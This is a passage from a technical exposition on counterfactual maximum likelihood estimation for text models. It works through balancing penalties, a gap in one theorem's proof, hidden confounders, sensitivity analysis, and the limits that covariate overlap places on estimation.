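Let u_j be the number of the n training examples that have label j, and W_j the Wasserstein distance between the representations of contexts with label j and those of all other contexts. Implicit CMLE minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (n / u_{t_i}) · [ −log p_θ(y_i | x_i, t_i) ] + α Σ_j (1 − u_j/n) · W_j.

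The weights n/u correct for labels that are rare in the whole dataset, not in a particular context. In the worked example with contexts a and b, each label accounts for half the data, so every example gets a weight of 2, and only the penalty can correct for the nine-to-one link between X and T.

Computing an exact Wasserstein distance means solving a linear program, which is too slow to repeat at every training step. Like Shalit and colleagues, Wang and colleagues use a fast approximation on each mini-batch. For each label j:

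1. Split the batch into contexts with label j and the rest, and compute the matrix M of distances between the representations of every cross-group pair.
2. Compute K = exp(−λM) entry by entry, with λ equal to 10 divided by the mean of M. Close pairs get large entries.
3. Rescale the rows and columns of K in alternation, ten times, so that their sums approach the mass each context should send or receive. The result is an approximate transport plan P, where P_kl is the mass moved from context k to context l.
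4. Add up P_kl · M_kl over all pairs. The total is the penalty for label j, and its gradient adjusts the network that produces Φ.

As printed, the algorithm gives each context with label j a mass of p_j, the label's overall share of the data, and every other context a mass of 1 − p_j. With three balanced labels, the total masses of the two groups are then in a ratio of 1 to 4, although a transport plan needs equal totals. Because masses within a group are equal, the error only multiplies the penalty by a constant, here four ninths of the batch size, which α can absorb. However, a value of α found for one batch size does not carry over to another.

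Wang and colleagues describe the whole loss as an unbiased estimate of the bound, but their estimate of the distance term is biased. Two random samples from one population nearly always differ, so their distance is positive even when X and T are unrelated. This matters for sentence inference because the premises in the raw MultiNLI corpus do not predict the labels. The true distance is therefore zero whatever the network computes, and the bound in Theorem 1 reduces to the ordinary loss. A mini-batch, however, usually contains different premises for different labels, so its penalty is positive, and the only effect of that penalty is to push the representations of all premises closer together.

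### Why the representation must be invertible

If Φ has an inverse, it keeps all the information in X, so the penalty can be exactly zero only if X has the same distribution under every label. When X predicts T, an invertible network can lower the penalty only by moving representations closer together. A network that doesn't have to be invertible can lower it to zero by discarding the information that predicts T.

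In the medical example, that is age. A representation without age is the same for every patient, so the penalty vanishes, and the model learns the raw success rates that CMLE was supposed to avoid. The table compares this model with the correct one, using the constant B_Φ that Theorem 1 requires for the correct one:

| Model | Factual loss | Penalty | Training objective | True CMLE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
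| Keeps age, predicts 80 and 40 per cent | 1.17 | 0.14 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Discards age, predicts 76 and 44 per cent | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.46 |

The training objective is lower for the worse model. In the second row, 1.24 isn't an upper bound on the true loss, which is higher. The ranking reverses if α is less than about half its theoretical value, so a weaker penalty than the theorem prescribes would work better here.

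The penalty depends only on X and T, not on Y. Shalit and colleagues acknowledge that their bound "ignores most of the details of the outcome". A feature that predicts the label therefore receives the same penalty whether or not it affects Y. The factual loss has to keep the network from discarding the features that do affect Y.

Invertible activation functions are not enough to make a neural network meet the invertibility condition, although Wang and colleagues say they are. A layer that maps 1,000 numbers to 100 sends many inputs to the same output whatever activation follows, and a square weight matrix can lose information too. The activ ​functions themselves may also not be invertible. BART, the 2019 language model that Wang and colleagues use as the text generator, uses the activation function GELU, which falls before it rises, so two inputs can give the same output.

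For text, strict invertibility is easier to get than this suggests. There are only finitely many sentences up to a given length, and a network with real-valued outputs will rarely give two of them exactly the same vector. Shalit and colleagues require only that different sentences get different vectors, because they define the inverse only on vectors that some context produces. But if the network places two sentences very close together and their losses differ, ℓ changes steeply between them and B_Φ becomes very large. The theorem still holds, but the bound is too high to be informative.

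### The unknown constant

Shalit and colleagues derive B_Φ for the Wasserstein distance under smoothness assumptions. It grows with how fast the outcome distribution changes with X, how steep the loss function is, and the ratio between the most and the least that Φ stretches distances. Nobody knows how fast the outcome distribution changes when X is a sentence. The log loss can be arbitrarily steep unless the model's probabilities stay above some positive minimum.

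In practice, both papers replace B_Φ with a tuned weight α. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.003 for sentence inference and 0.0002 for image captions. With α fixed, a network can cut the penalty tenfold without changing its predictions by making all its vectors ten times smaller and scaling them back up in the next layer. In the theorem, B_Φ would rise tenfold and cancel the reduction. Shalit and colleagues prevent this problem by normalizing Φ. Wang and colleagues describe no such step, but the normalization built into Transformer networks limits the shrinking to what its learned scale factors allow.

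Choosing α is also harder than choosing an ordinary hyperparameter, because validation data contain only one outcome per context and the counterfactual loss can't be computed from them. On a simulated dataset, Shalit and colleagues selected α by using the outcome of the most similar person in the other treatment group as a stand-in for the missing outcome. Wang and colleagues chose their hyperparameters by performance on development sets. If a development set has the same link between X and T as the training data, performance on it gives no reason to prefer a model that ignores the link.

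### Explicit CMLE: a second model judges generated examples

Explicit CMLE first trains an auxiliary classifier p_φ(T | X, Y), the judge, on the observational data by ordinary maximum likelihood. It then uses the loss J_φ(t, x, y) = −log p_φ(t | x, y) and does not modify the representation. The judge can estimate whether a generated sentence is a contradiction, even though nobody can compare it with the contradiction a worker would have written. A label has only a few possible values, so its distribution is much easier to learn than that of a sentence.

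Overlap implies that p(t | x) lies between two constants, δ₁ and δ₂. Theorem 2 then gives the bound

E_X [ Σ_t ℓ(X, t) ] ≤ E_{X,T} [ (1/δ₁) · E[ −log p_θ(Y_T | X, T) ] + Σ_{i≠T} ( p(i | X) / p(T | X) ) · E[ J_φ(i, X, Y_i) ] ] + μ,

with μ = (1/δ₁ − 1/δ₂ − m + 1) · log m. The first term is the generator's ordinary loss, scaled up. The second is the judge's loss on outcomes for the labels that a context did not receive.

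To turn this into a training loss, Wang and colleagues drop μ, which does not depend on the generator, and multiply the rest by δ₁. They replace the sum over the other labels with one label chosen at random, and treat the ratio p(i | x) / p(t | x) as a constant. The result is

(1/n) Σ_i [ −log p_θ(y_i | x_i, t_i) + α · J_φ(k_i, x_i, ŷ_i) ],

where k_i is a random label other than t_i, and ŷ_i is what the generator writes for context x_i and label k_i. For each training pair, the generator learns from the recorded hypothesis and also writes one for a different label, which the judge scores.

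The weight α stands for (m − 1) · δ₁²/δ₂. If every label is about equally likely in every context, as Wang and colleagues expect in most cases, this is roughly 2/3 for three labels and 1/2 for two. They set α to 0.1 for sentence inference, which has three labels, and to 0.0001 for captions, which have two.

### Passing a gradient through generated text

The judge's loss can improve the generator only if a small change in the generator's parameters produces a small change in the loss. Choosing a word breaks this, because the choice stays the same until it suddenly switches. Wang and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax method, which replaces the chosen word with a blend of all words in the vocabulary. If word i has probability π_i and g_i is a draw of Gumbel noise, its share of the blend is

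z_i = exp( (log π_i + g_i) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( (log π_j + g_j) / τ ).

Suppose three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.31, −0.10 and −2.60, so an ordinary draw would select the second word. With the temperature τ at 1, the blend is 43, 53 and 4 per cent. At τ = 0.1 it is 11, 89 and 0 per cent, close to a definite choice. The shares vary smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass through them, but the judge receives mixtures of words that never occur in real sentences.

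One alternative they mention is REINFORCE, which samples real words and adjusts each sample's log-probability in proportion to its score. Continuous outcomes need neither method, because one can write Y as a smooth function of the parameters and random noise that does not depend on them.

### The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap

The proof applies Bayes' rule to the counterfactual part of the objective. Under random assignment,

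−log p(y | x, t) = −log p^I(t | x, y) − log p^I(y | x) − log m.

Adding and subtracting the judge's log-probability splits the counterfactual loss into three parts, which Wang and colleagues call ξ₀, ξ₁ and ξ₂. The first, ξ₀, is the judge's loss, which they rearrange correctly in the proof. The second, ξ₁, is the difference between the judge's log-probability and the interventional one. They bound it by m(δ₂ − δ₁) · log m, but to do so they treat the generator's distribution as if it were the true one. A more serious problem is in ξ₂, which consists of the terms −log p^I(y | x) − log m.

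1. With random labels, p^I(y | x) is the average over i of p_θ(Y_i = y | x). Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so −log p^I(y | x) ≤ −(1/m) Σ_i log p_θ(Y_i = y | x). This is correct.
2. In every term of that sum, y is a draw from Y_t. When i differs from t, the term scores an outcome produced for one label by its probability under another, such as a contradiction by its probability as an entailment. If the labels make a real difference to Y, these terms are large.
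3. The following lines write the sum as though each Y_i were scored on its own draws. The large terms disappear, and (m − 1)/m times the generator's own losses takes their place.
4. The last line also averages over contexts that received label t, whereas the line before averages over all contexts.

A small example confirms that the conclusion is false. Suppose there are two labels, each with probability one half in every context, and Y equals T. If the generator and the judge are exact, the CMLE objective and both expectations in the theorem are 0. With δ₁ = 0.4 and δ₂ = 0.6, μ is −0.12, so the theorem implies that 0 ≤ −0.12.

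The inequality at the end of the proof also differs from the one in the theorem. Its constant makes the bound −0.42 in the same case, and it has no ratio p(i | x) / p(t | x). The ratio matters when labels are unbalanced. In context a of the worked example, where label 1 has probability 0.9, the theorem gives the judge's loss a weight of 0.9 for label 1 and 0.1 for label 2. The appendix reverses these weights, which makes more sense because label 2 is usually missing. The training loss treats the ratio as constant, so it happens to follow the appendix.

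One can repair the theorem by setting μ to zero, but then the judge contributes nothing. Every label has a probability of at least δ₁, and the log loss of text is never negative, so

Σ_t ℓ(x, t) ≤ (1/δ₁) · Σ_t p(t | x) · ℓ(x, t).

The right side, averaged over contexts, is the ordinary training loss divided by δ₁. Overlap is enough to make this an upper bound on the CMLE objective. The judge's loss is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound.

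### What the judging term does to the generator

The proof begins with outcomes drawn from the true distribution of Y_i. For those outcomes, the judge's loss does not depend on the generator's parameters θ, so minimising the bound would amount to ordinary maximum likelihood. The judge affects training only because Wang and colleagues draw ŷ from the generator instead. This change is hard to see in the theorem's notation, where both expectations are under p_θ, but the training loss uses recorded outcomes for the first and generated ones for the second.

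Taking both from the generator would not help. A generator that always wrote the same suitable hypothesis for each premise and label would have almost no loss by either measure, but would give zero probability to the many other hypotheses that workers wrote.

Explicit CMLE is therefore best understood as ordinary training plus a reward for text that a classifier can recognize. The reward may well help, particularly if the generator would otherwise make too little use of the label. But it is highest for the most recognizable outcomes, not for a representative sample. As the previous section showed, a sufficiently flexible generator with enough data reaches the right p(y | x, t) by ordinary training, and adding the reward pulls it away from that distribution.

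The size of the pull can depend on the shortcut because the judge learned from observational data. In the worked example, Y is 1 with probability 0.7 under label 1 in both contexts. If the judge has learned the observational probabilities exactly and α is 0.1, the training loss is lowest when the generator produces Y = 1 under label 1 with probability 0.70 in context a but 0.86 in context b. Label 1 is rare in b, so only one case in ten there trains the generator toward the true rate, while the other nine apply the reward. As a result, the generator's p(y | x, t) depends on X, although the true distribution does not.

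### From generator to classifier

For image captions the generator is the final product. In sentence inference the aim is a classifier, which takes a third step:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa in the ordinary way on SNLI and MultiNLI. This model, NLI-RoBERTa, is the judge.
2. Fine-tune BART with Implicit or Explicit CMLE to write hypotheses.
3. For each training example, generate a hypothesis for each of the two missing labels, discard those to which NLI-RoBERTa gives a different label from the intended one, and fine-tune a fresh copy of RoBERTa on the original and generated examples together.

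The two training sets have about 943,000 examples, so the generator produces nearly 1.9 million more before filtering. Both theorems bound the loss for predicting Y, so neither covers this classifier. The bounds are also too loose to show that the generated data are close to the interventional distribution.

Filtering can undo the correction entirely. Suppose 100 training examples have context b, 10 with label 1 and 90 with label 2. Generating the missing label for each gives 100 examples of both labels, and X no longer predicts T. But an ordinary classifier assigns label 2 to everything in context b, so using it as a filter discards all 90 generated examples with label 1 and keeps all 10 with label 2. The enlarged dataset has 100 examples with label 2 and 10 with label 1, which strengthens the shortcut from a ratio of 9 to 1 to a ratio of 10 to 1.

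An unbiased filter would remove the link between X and T but distort p(y | x, t) in another way, by rejecting every generated example of label 1 with Y = 0, even though 30 per cent of real examples with that label have Y = 0. The example is extreme because Y is weak evidence and the link is strong. In sentence inference, the text of the two sentences usually determines the label, so the filter mostly removes hypotheses that do not fit. The risk is greater when the shortcut is stronger, which is also when correction is most needed.

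The same model, NLI-RoBERTa, serves as the judge, the filter and the ordinary baseline in the final comparison. Explicit CMLE trains the generator to score well under this model, so the generator's hypotheses will pass the filter more often even if they are no better. An independent filter would at least avoid errors shared by the judge and the filter.

### Computing cost

Wang and colleagues report these approximate training times:

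| Task and model | Training | Hours | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: RoBERTa classifier | Ordinary, original data | 4 | 4 Titan RTX |
| Inference: BART generator | Ordinary or Implicit CMLE | 13 | 4 Titan RTX |
| Inference: BART generator | Explicit CMLE | 8 | 4 Tesla V100 |
| Inference: RoBERTa classifier | Ordinary, enlarged data | 12 | 4 Titan RTX |
| Captions | Ordinary, original data | 20 | 1 Titan RTX |
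| Captions | Ordinary or Implicit CMLE, enlarged data | 40 | 1 Titan RTX |
| Captions | Explicit CMLE, enlarged data | 80 | 2 Titan RTX |

The balancing penalty adds no noticeable time to ordinary training on the same data. Explicit CMLE took only eight hours on text because it ran on different hardware, and Wang and colleagues say it would take much longer on the Titan cards. GPU-hours are a fairer comparison. Based on the figures in the captions, Explicit CMLE used 160 and Implicit CMLE used 40.

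A classifier for sentence inference needs all three steps. With Implicit CMLE, they take about 29 hours on four cards, seven times as long as the ordinary classifier, excluding the time to generate the 1.9 million hypotheses. The simplest correction in the previous section, subtracting the log-probabilities of a classifier trained on premises alone, would need one extra classifier and no generator.

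## Theory: what goes wrong with hidden confounders and thin overlap

If a hidden common cause links T and Y, unconfoundedness fails and CMLE gives a wrong answer no matter how much data it has. When overlap is thin because some labels are very rare in some contexts, the right answer is still identifiable, but the data contain little evidence about it.

### A hidden confounder

Suppose two annotators each wrote half of a dataset, and nobody recorded who wrote which example. Let U be 1 for one annotator and 0 for the other. An example has label 1 with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0. Its hypothesis is terse (Y = 1) with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0, regardless of the label. To keep the arithmetic simple, X affects neither the label nor whether the hypothesis is terse.

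The annotator with U = 1 wrote 80 per cent of the examples with label 1 and 20 per cent of those with label 2. Therefore:

- p(Y = 1 | T = 1) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
- p(Y = 1 | T = 2) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Assigning labels at random would make both figures 0.5, because changing the label does not change who is writing.

CMLE cannot remove this link. X does not predict T, so every example gets the same weight, there is nothing to subtract, and the true value of the balancing penalty is zero. A generator trained on these data produces terse hypotheses 68 per cent of the time for label 1, so adding its output to the dataset reproduces the link. The resulting classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.68 whenever the hypothesis is terse. When labels are assigned at random, its accuracy falls from 68 to 50 per cent and its log loss rises from 0.63 to 0.76, which is worse than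 the 0.69 of uniform guessing. The earlier guarantee that an interventional classifier never does worse than uniform guessing does not apply here, because it assumed that p(y | x, t) stays fixed, and in this example p(y | x, t) changes when labels are assigned differently.

### Why the data cannot reveal it

In a second dataset, a single annotator writes every text, and a fair coin determines each label. Here the label does affect the style, so the annotator writes tersely 68 per cent of the time for label 1 and 32 per cent of the time for the other label. Both datasets contain the four combinations of T and Y in the same proportions, 34 per cent for each of the two common ones and 16 per cent for each of the others. CMLE is right only about the second dataset, but no test that uses only X, T and Y can distinguish the two.

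The data do not include the value of Y_1 for the examples that received label 2. If we assume unconfoundedness, we infer that 68 per cent of these examples would have been terse under label 1, but in the first dataset the true figure is 32 per cent.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how little can be concluded without the assumption. The missing share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so p(Y_1 = 1) lies between 0.34 and 0.84, and p(Y_2 = 1) between 0.16 and 0.66. The effect of the label is then between −0.32 and 0.68. For a yes-or-no outcome, such bounds always have a width of 1 and include zero, so they cannot establish that the label has any effect.

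Extra data sometimes allow an indirect check for hidden confounders. The textbook describes a flu study in which the apparent benefit of vaccination was greater before the flu season, when the vaccine had little to protect against, probably because of confounding. For labelled text, one could test whether, for a given premise, the label predicts something it should not affect, such as the time of day a worker wrote the hypothesis. If it does, the two probably share a hidden common cause. A dataset that passes this test may still be confounded in other ways.

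### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues carried out the first one in 1959, after the statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. They calculated that the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link, which they thought implausible. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) reports that geneticists have since found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer. At a fixed level of smoking, however, two copies raise the odds of cancer by a factor of only about 1.7, which is far too small an effect to explain the link.

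Later work takes into account both links of the confounder. Let a be the ratio of how common U = 1 is under the two labels, and b the ratio by which U = 1 raises the probability of the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* proves that if the label has no effect, the observed ratio R between the two outcome rates satisfies

R ≤ a · b / (a + b − 1).

The larger of a and b must therefore be at least R + √(R(R − 1)), which is called the E-value. For the two annotators, R is 0.68/0.32, or 2.125, and the E-value is 3.67. The actual confounder has a = b = 4, which is above this threshold. An analyst who thought that annotators could not differ so much would have wrongly concluded that the label affects terseness. Critics point out that the E-value depends only on R, so it doesn't show which confounders exist.

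For a classifier, a different measure is more convenient. Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, build on the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that unconfoundedness would hold given both X and U. It also assumes that learning U would multiply or divide the odds of label 1, given X, by at most a number Λ. By Bayes' rule, the unseen distribution of Y_1 among cases with label 2 then differs from the observed p(y | x, 1) by a factor of at most Λ. With p for p(T = 1 | x), this gives:

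- p(Y_1 = y | x) = A · p(y | x, 1), with A between p + (1 − p)/Λ and p + (1 − p)Λ
- p(Y_2 = y | x) = B · p(y | x, 2), with B between (1 − p) + p/Λ and (1 − p) + pΛ

The ratio A/B always lies between 1/Λ and Λ, so the true interventional odds of label 1 are within a factor of Λ of the odds that CMLE targets, whatever p is.

In the annotator example Λ is 4, since learning U moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 or 1:4. CMLE's odds for a terse hypothesis are 2.125 and the true odds are 1, so they differ by a factor of 2.125, which is within the limit of 4. A prediction with probability 0.70 could be reversed only by a confounder with Λ above 2.33, and one with probability 0.95 only by a confounder with Λ above 19. These thresholds assume accurate probabilities, so an overconfident network will look more robust than it is.

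Applying a single limit Λ to every case can be unrealistic. Cui and Li mention people who are almost certain to smoke because of peer pressure. In text, the equivalent might be a few annotators who nearly always produce the same label. Cui and Li's model applies the limit to most cases and allows confounding of any strength in a chosen fraction.

### Judging whether a confounder is plausible

The threshold means little without a judgement about which confounders are plausible. Zhang and Small compare two medical studies that later trials contradicted. In the first, caffeine during pregnancy appeared to multiply the risk of low birth weight by 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval starting at 1.1. Hidden factors that raised the risk by a tenth could explain away that lower limit, so the later contradiction is unsurprising. In the second, terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived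 about 160 days longer than similar patients who did not, with an interval starting at 100 days. The researchers had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and doctors had apparently classed the vitamin C patients as terminal much earlier, so a hidden factor that added 100 days was more plausible than it sounds.

One remedy is to compare the hidden confounder with measured ones. In a study that Zhang and Small re-examine, girls who had lost a sibling completed 0.52 fewer years of education, and having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. A hidden factor that matters no more than having such a mother cannot reverse the sign of the estimate, but the comparison is inconclusive after allowing for sampling error. For a text dataset, one could leave a recorded variable such as genre out of X and measure how much the classifier's odds change.

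The conclusion of a sensitivity analysis can depend on the benchmark used for the hidden confounder's strength. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) studies one outcome that its measured covariates predict only weakly. Using those covariates as the benchmark would make almost any result look robust, so the paper instead uses the influence of the strongest confounder it found for a different outcome, total device usage. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that sensitivity analysis "cannot substitute for thoughtful covariate selection". It considers studies especially vulnerable to hidden confounding when the exposure is closely tied to measured differences in lifestyle. By the same reasoning, hidden confounding by U is a greater concern in a dataset where X strongly predicts T.

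*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) puts a prior distribution on the confounder's strength, which replaces the threshold with a probability. The result is easier to use, but it depends on the prior, which the data cannot correct because the confounder is unobserved.

Recording the confounder is better than any of these methods. If the dataset named the annotator, U would become part of X, and CMLE would learn that terseness does not help predict the label. But each annotator's labels are split 80 to 20, so overlap would be worse than before. If each annotator had used only one label, recording U would restore unconfoundedness but eliminate overlap.

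### How much data thin overlap wastes

Take n examples with the same context x and two labels, and let p be the probability of label 1. The CMLE weights are 1/(2p) for label 1 and 1/(2(1 − p)) for label 2. A standard measure of what a weighted sample is worth, the effective sample size, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

n² / [ np/(4p²) + n(1 − p)/(4(1 − p)²) ] = n · 4p(1 − p).

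| Probability of the commoner label | What 1,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 640 |
| 0.9 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 4 |

With many contexts, the effective fraction is the harmonic mean of 4p(1 − p) over the examples, so a few contexts with p near 0 or 1 can dominate it. If 90 per cent of the examples have p = 0.5 and the other 10 per cent have p = 0.99, the effective sample size is only 29 per cent of the actual size.

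Better weights would not solve the problem. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) cites a lower limit on the variance of any well-behaved estimator that estimates an average effect without assumptions about how the outcome depends on X. If outcomes are equally variable under both labels, the part of this limit due to outcome noise grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), the same rate as in the table.

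Such estimators need strict overlap to have reliable guarantees, which means that p must stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. The second CMLE bound also needs strict overlap. Wang and colleagues derive the bound's constants δ₁ and δ₂ from plain overlap, but plain overlap guarantees such constants only when the number of possible contexts is finite.

### Why many covariates make overlap rare

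Strict overlap looks like a mild condition on each case separately. D'Amour and colleagues prove that it greatly restricts how far the two groups can differ overall. Let X consist of d covariates X_1, …, X_d, and let the two labels be equally common. Then

(1/d) Σ_k | E[X_k | T = 1] − E[X_k | T = 2] | ≤ √(λ/d) · √( 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ).

The left side is the average imbalance, the difference between the two groups' means averaged over all covariates. On the right, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix within one label group, and we can use whichever group gives the smaller value. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the covariates move together.

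The proof starts from the density ratio p(x | T = 1)/p(x | T = 2). When η is 0.1, strict overlap keeps this ratio between 1/9 and 9. The further the ratio can be from 1, the more the mean of a function of X can differ between the groups, so bounding the ratio bounds the difference. Applying this bound to the weighted sum of covariates on which the groups differ most gives the result.

For independent covariates with a variance of 1, λ is 1 regardless of the number of covariates, d. With η = 0.1, the average imbalance can be at most 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000, and it must approach zero as d grows.

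This happens because small pieces of evidence about the label add up. Suppose X consists of independent yes-or-no features, each present in 55 per cent of cases with label 1 and 45 per cent of cases with label 2. One such feature barely predicts the label, but with 100 of them the typical odds in favour of the correct label are about 7 to 1, and with 1,000 they are about 500 million to 1. D'Amour and colleagues also give a limit on the total evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups. At η = 0.1 the limit is 1.76, which 88 of these features exceed.

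The theorem's bound does not shrink if the covariates are so strongly correlated that a few underlying dimensions account for nearly all their variance, because λ then grows as fast as d. Overlap can also survive if the label depends on only a few features of X, or on none. Detailed text threatens overlap only if something in the text influenced the label. In the raw MultiNLI corpus, for example, even a very detailed premise does not predict the label.

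### The tension in text and images

Researchers often defend unconfoundedness by adding covariates, arguing that a richer X leaves fewer confounders hidden. But the theorem shows that this has a drawback, because a richer X also predicts the label better and so reduces overlap. Sentences and images are among the richest covariates, so they are especially prone to this problem.

Adding covariates to X can increase the bias from a hidden confounder. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives an example in which a covariate affects the outcome only through the treatment, while a hidden U affects both treatment and outcome. When the covariate strongly affects the treatment, the bias is 0.01 without adjusting for it and 0.50 with adjustment. Adjusting removes the variation in the treatment that the covariate causes, so U accounts for a larger share of what remains. In a labelled dataset, adjusting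 for a detail of the premise that influenced the choice of label but not the wording of the hypothesis could increase bias in the same way.

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, measured the loss of overlap in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. The share of patients whose estimated probability of treatment fell below 0.03 or above 0.97 was 8 per cent with structured variables, such as age and laboratory results, and 26 per cent with clinical notes.

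Some of this may be estimation error. Zhang and Cai simulated a treatment that depended on a single hidden variable with good overlap, but they observed only many noisy proxies for that variable. The estimated treatment probabilities still clustered near 0 and 1, and more so as they added proxies. A result from D'Amour and colleagues implies that the true probabilities given the proxies cannot be more extreme than those given the hidden variable, so the extremes must have come from the fitted model.

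One can check whether overlap is really thin by training a classifier to predict T from X alone and measuring its accuracy on new examples, so that overfitting does not inflate the result. Strict overlap limits the accuracy of any such classifier to 1 − η. If one reaches 97 per cent, η is at most 0.03, apart from sampling error.

### Trimming and changing the target population

The simplest response is trimming, which drops every case whose p lies outside a chosen range. D'Amour and colleagues show that keeping only cases with p between η and 1 − η retains at most a fraction (1 − accuracy)/η of them, where accuracy is that of the best classifier of T from X. At 97 per cent accuracy, trimming to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 keeps at most 30 per cent of the cases. Trimming is especially harmful for CMLE because the shortcut is strongest in the contexts with the most extreme p, and the trained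 classifier will still have to label such contexts using only what it learned from others.

Overlap weights reduce the influence of extreme contexts gradually. With two labels, an example with label 1 gets the weight 1 − p and one with label 2 gets p. Both labels have a total weight proportional to p(1 − p) in each context, so X no longer predicts T, and no weight exceeds 1. The effective fraction becomes the ordinary mean of 4p(1 − p) instead of the harmonic mean, which raises it from 29 to 90 per cent in the dataset where a tenth of the examples have p = 0.99. Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline uses these weights when there are two labels and the bias-only model has learned p(t | x).

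Both methods change the population. This is a large loss for someone estimating a drug's average effect, because the estimate then covers only patients whose doctors might have chosen either treatment. Cui and Li prove that some such change is unavoidable when p can be 0 or 1, because the data then identify a weighted average effect only if the weights are zero wherever p takes those values. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a compromise that shifts the population on some covariates and keeps the original distribution of the others.

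Overlap weighting does less harm to a classifier that takes X as input. The correct output, p^I(t | x, y), is defined separately for each context, so changing how often contexts occur does not alter it. The classifier does become less accurate in contexts that now get little weight in training. For CMLE, overlap weights therefore look like a better default than the original weights, unless the rare combinations matter most in use.

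### Looking for overlap in a learned representation

A third approach keeps every case and simplifies X. If a network maps X to a representation Φ(X) that discards some of what predicts the label, the groups will overlap more. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, work out what this can cost. They measure poor overlap by the average, over cases with label 2, of the squared density ratio between the groups. It equals 1 when the groups are identical. They prove that no representation can make this measure worse, and that the bias a representation introduces is at most

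√(outcome variation that Φ discards) × √(improvement in overlap).

The outcome variation here is the variance, among cases with label 2, of the expected outcome given X that remains after one knows Φ(X).

In the medical example, young patients make up 90 per cent of surgical patients and 10 per cent of drug patients, so the density ratio is 9 for the young and 1/9 for the old. The overlap measure is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9/81, or about 8.1. Discarding age reduces it to 1, which indicates perfect overlap. The expected outcome among drug patients is 0.8 for the young and 0.4 for the old, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The bound on the bias is 0.12 × √7.1 = 0.32, which equals the actual bias, the gap between success rates of 76 and 44 per cent that appears when one ignores age. If age had no effect on blood pressure, the standard deviation would be zero and discarding age would cause no bias.

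A good representation therefore keeps what predicts the outcome and discards what predicts only the label. Implicit CMLE does not directly optimize for this, because its balancing penalty is computed without Y. The bound also shows a dilemma in the method's theory between improving overlap and keeping all measured confounders. An invertible representation discards nothing, so it leaves overlap unchanged, even if the penalty has moved the two groups very close together. A non-invertible representation can improve overlap, but may turn a measured confounder into a hidden one. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) gives a way to estimate limits on the resulting bias after training.

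Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, conclude that balancing helps only if outcomes or effects vary little where overlap is poor. Text data need not meet this condition. In an experiment on clinical notes with simulated outcomes, Zhang and Cai compared Shalit and colleagues' network with and without the balancing penalty. The average error in the treatment effect was 0.143 with the penalty and 0.145 without it.

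Zhang and Cai propose selecting a small set of words instead. They train the selector to predict both treatment and outcome, and penalise any remaining dependence between the two prediction errors, because such dependence can indicate that the selection has dropped a confounder. In the simulated data, 11 per cent of the probabilities were extreme, compared with 31 per cent for an earlier text model, and the error of the weighted estimate was roughly halved. But when the confounding information was spread through the whole document, selecting words gave more bias than using all of them. On the real sepsis records, the method left no extreme probabilities, but that alone is weak evidence of success, because a representation that discarded everything would also leave none.

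### Relying on extrapolation

The remaining option is to assume that patterns in the outcome carry over from contexts with good overlap to those without. If a label changes hypotheses in the same way for every premise, a model can learn the change from premises where both labels are common and apply it to other premises. CMLE's text generator does this whenever it writes a hypothesis for a label that similar premises never received.

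The output of such a model doesn't show when the pattern fails to carry over. In Zhang and Cai's simulated data, estimates that relied entirely on predicted outcomes had smaller errors than weighted ones, but their 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect in only 8 to 21 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues' own simulation also depends on extrapolation, because fixed thresholds on X determine the label, so each context can receive only one label.

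## Simulations in which the true counterfactual outcomes are known

Most real data record one outcome per case, so nobody can check a model's predictions for the labels that the case did not receive. A randomised trial can measure a model's average loss under random labels, but it still records only one outcome per patient. Shalit and colleagues also point out that its treatment groups already match, so a balancing penalty has nothing to correct. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equation for Y and can calculate every potential outcome. The researcher's choice of equations also determines how hard the problem is, so the equations matter as much as the results.

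### The CMLE simulation

Wang and colleagues drew 100 independent covariates from a standard normal distribution. They applied a different function to each of the first five, added the results, and assigned label 1 if the sum was at most 4, label 2 if it was between 4 and 5, and label 3 if it was above 5. Under their formulas, the sum has a mean of about 3.7 and a standard deviation of about 3.6, so only about one case in ten gets label 2.

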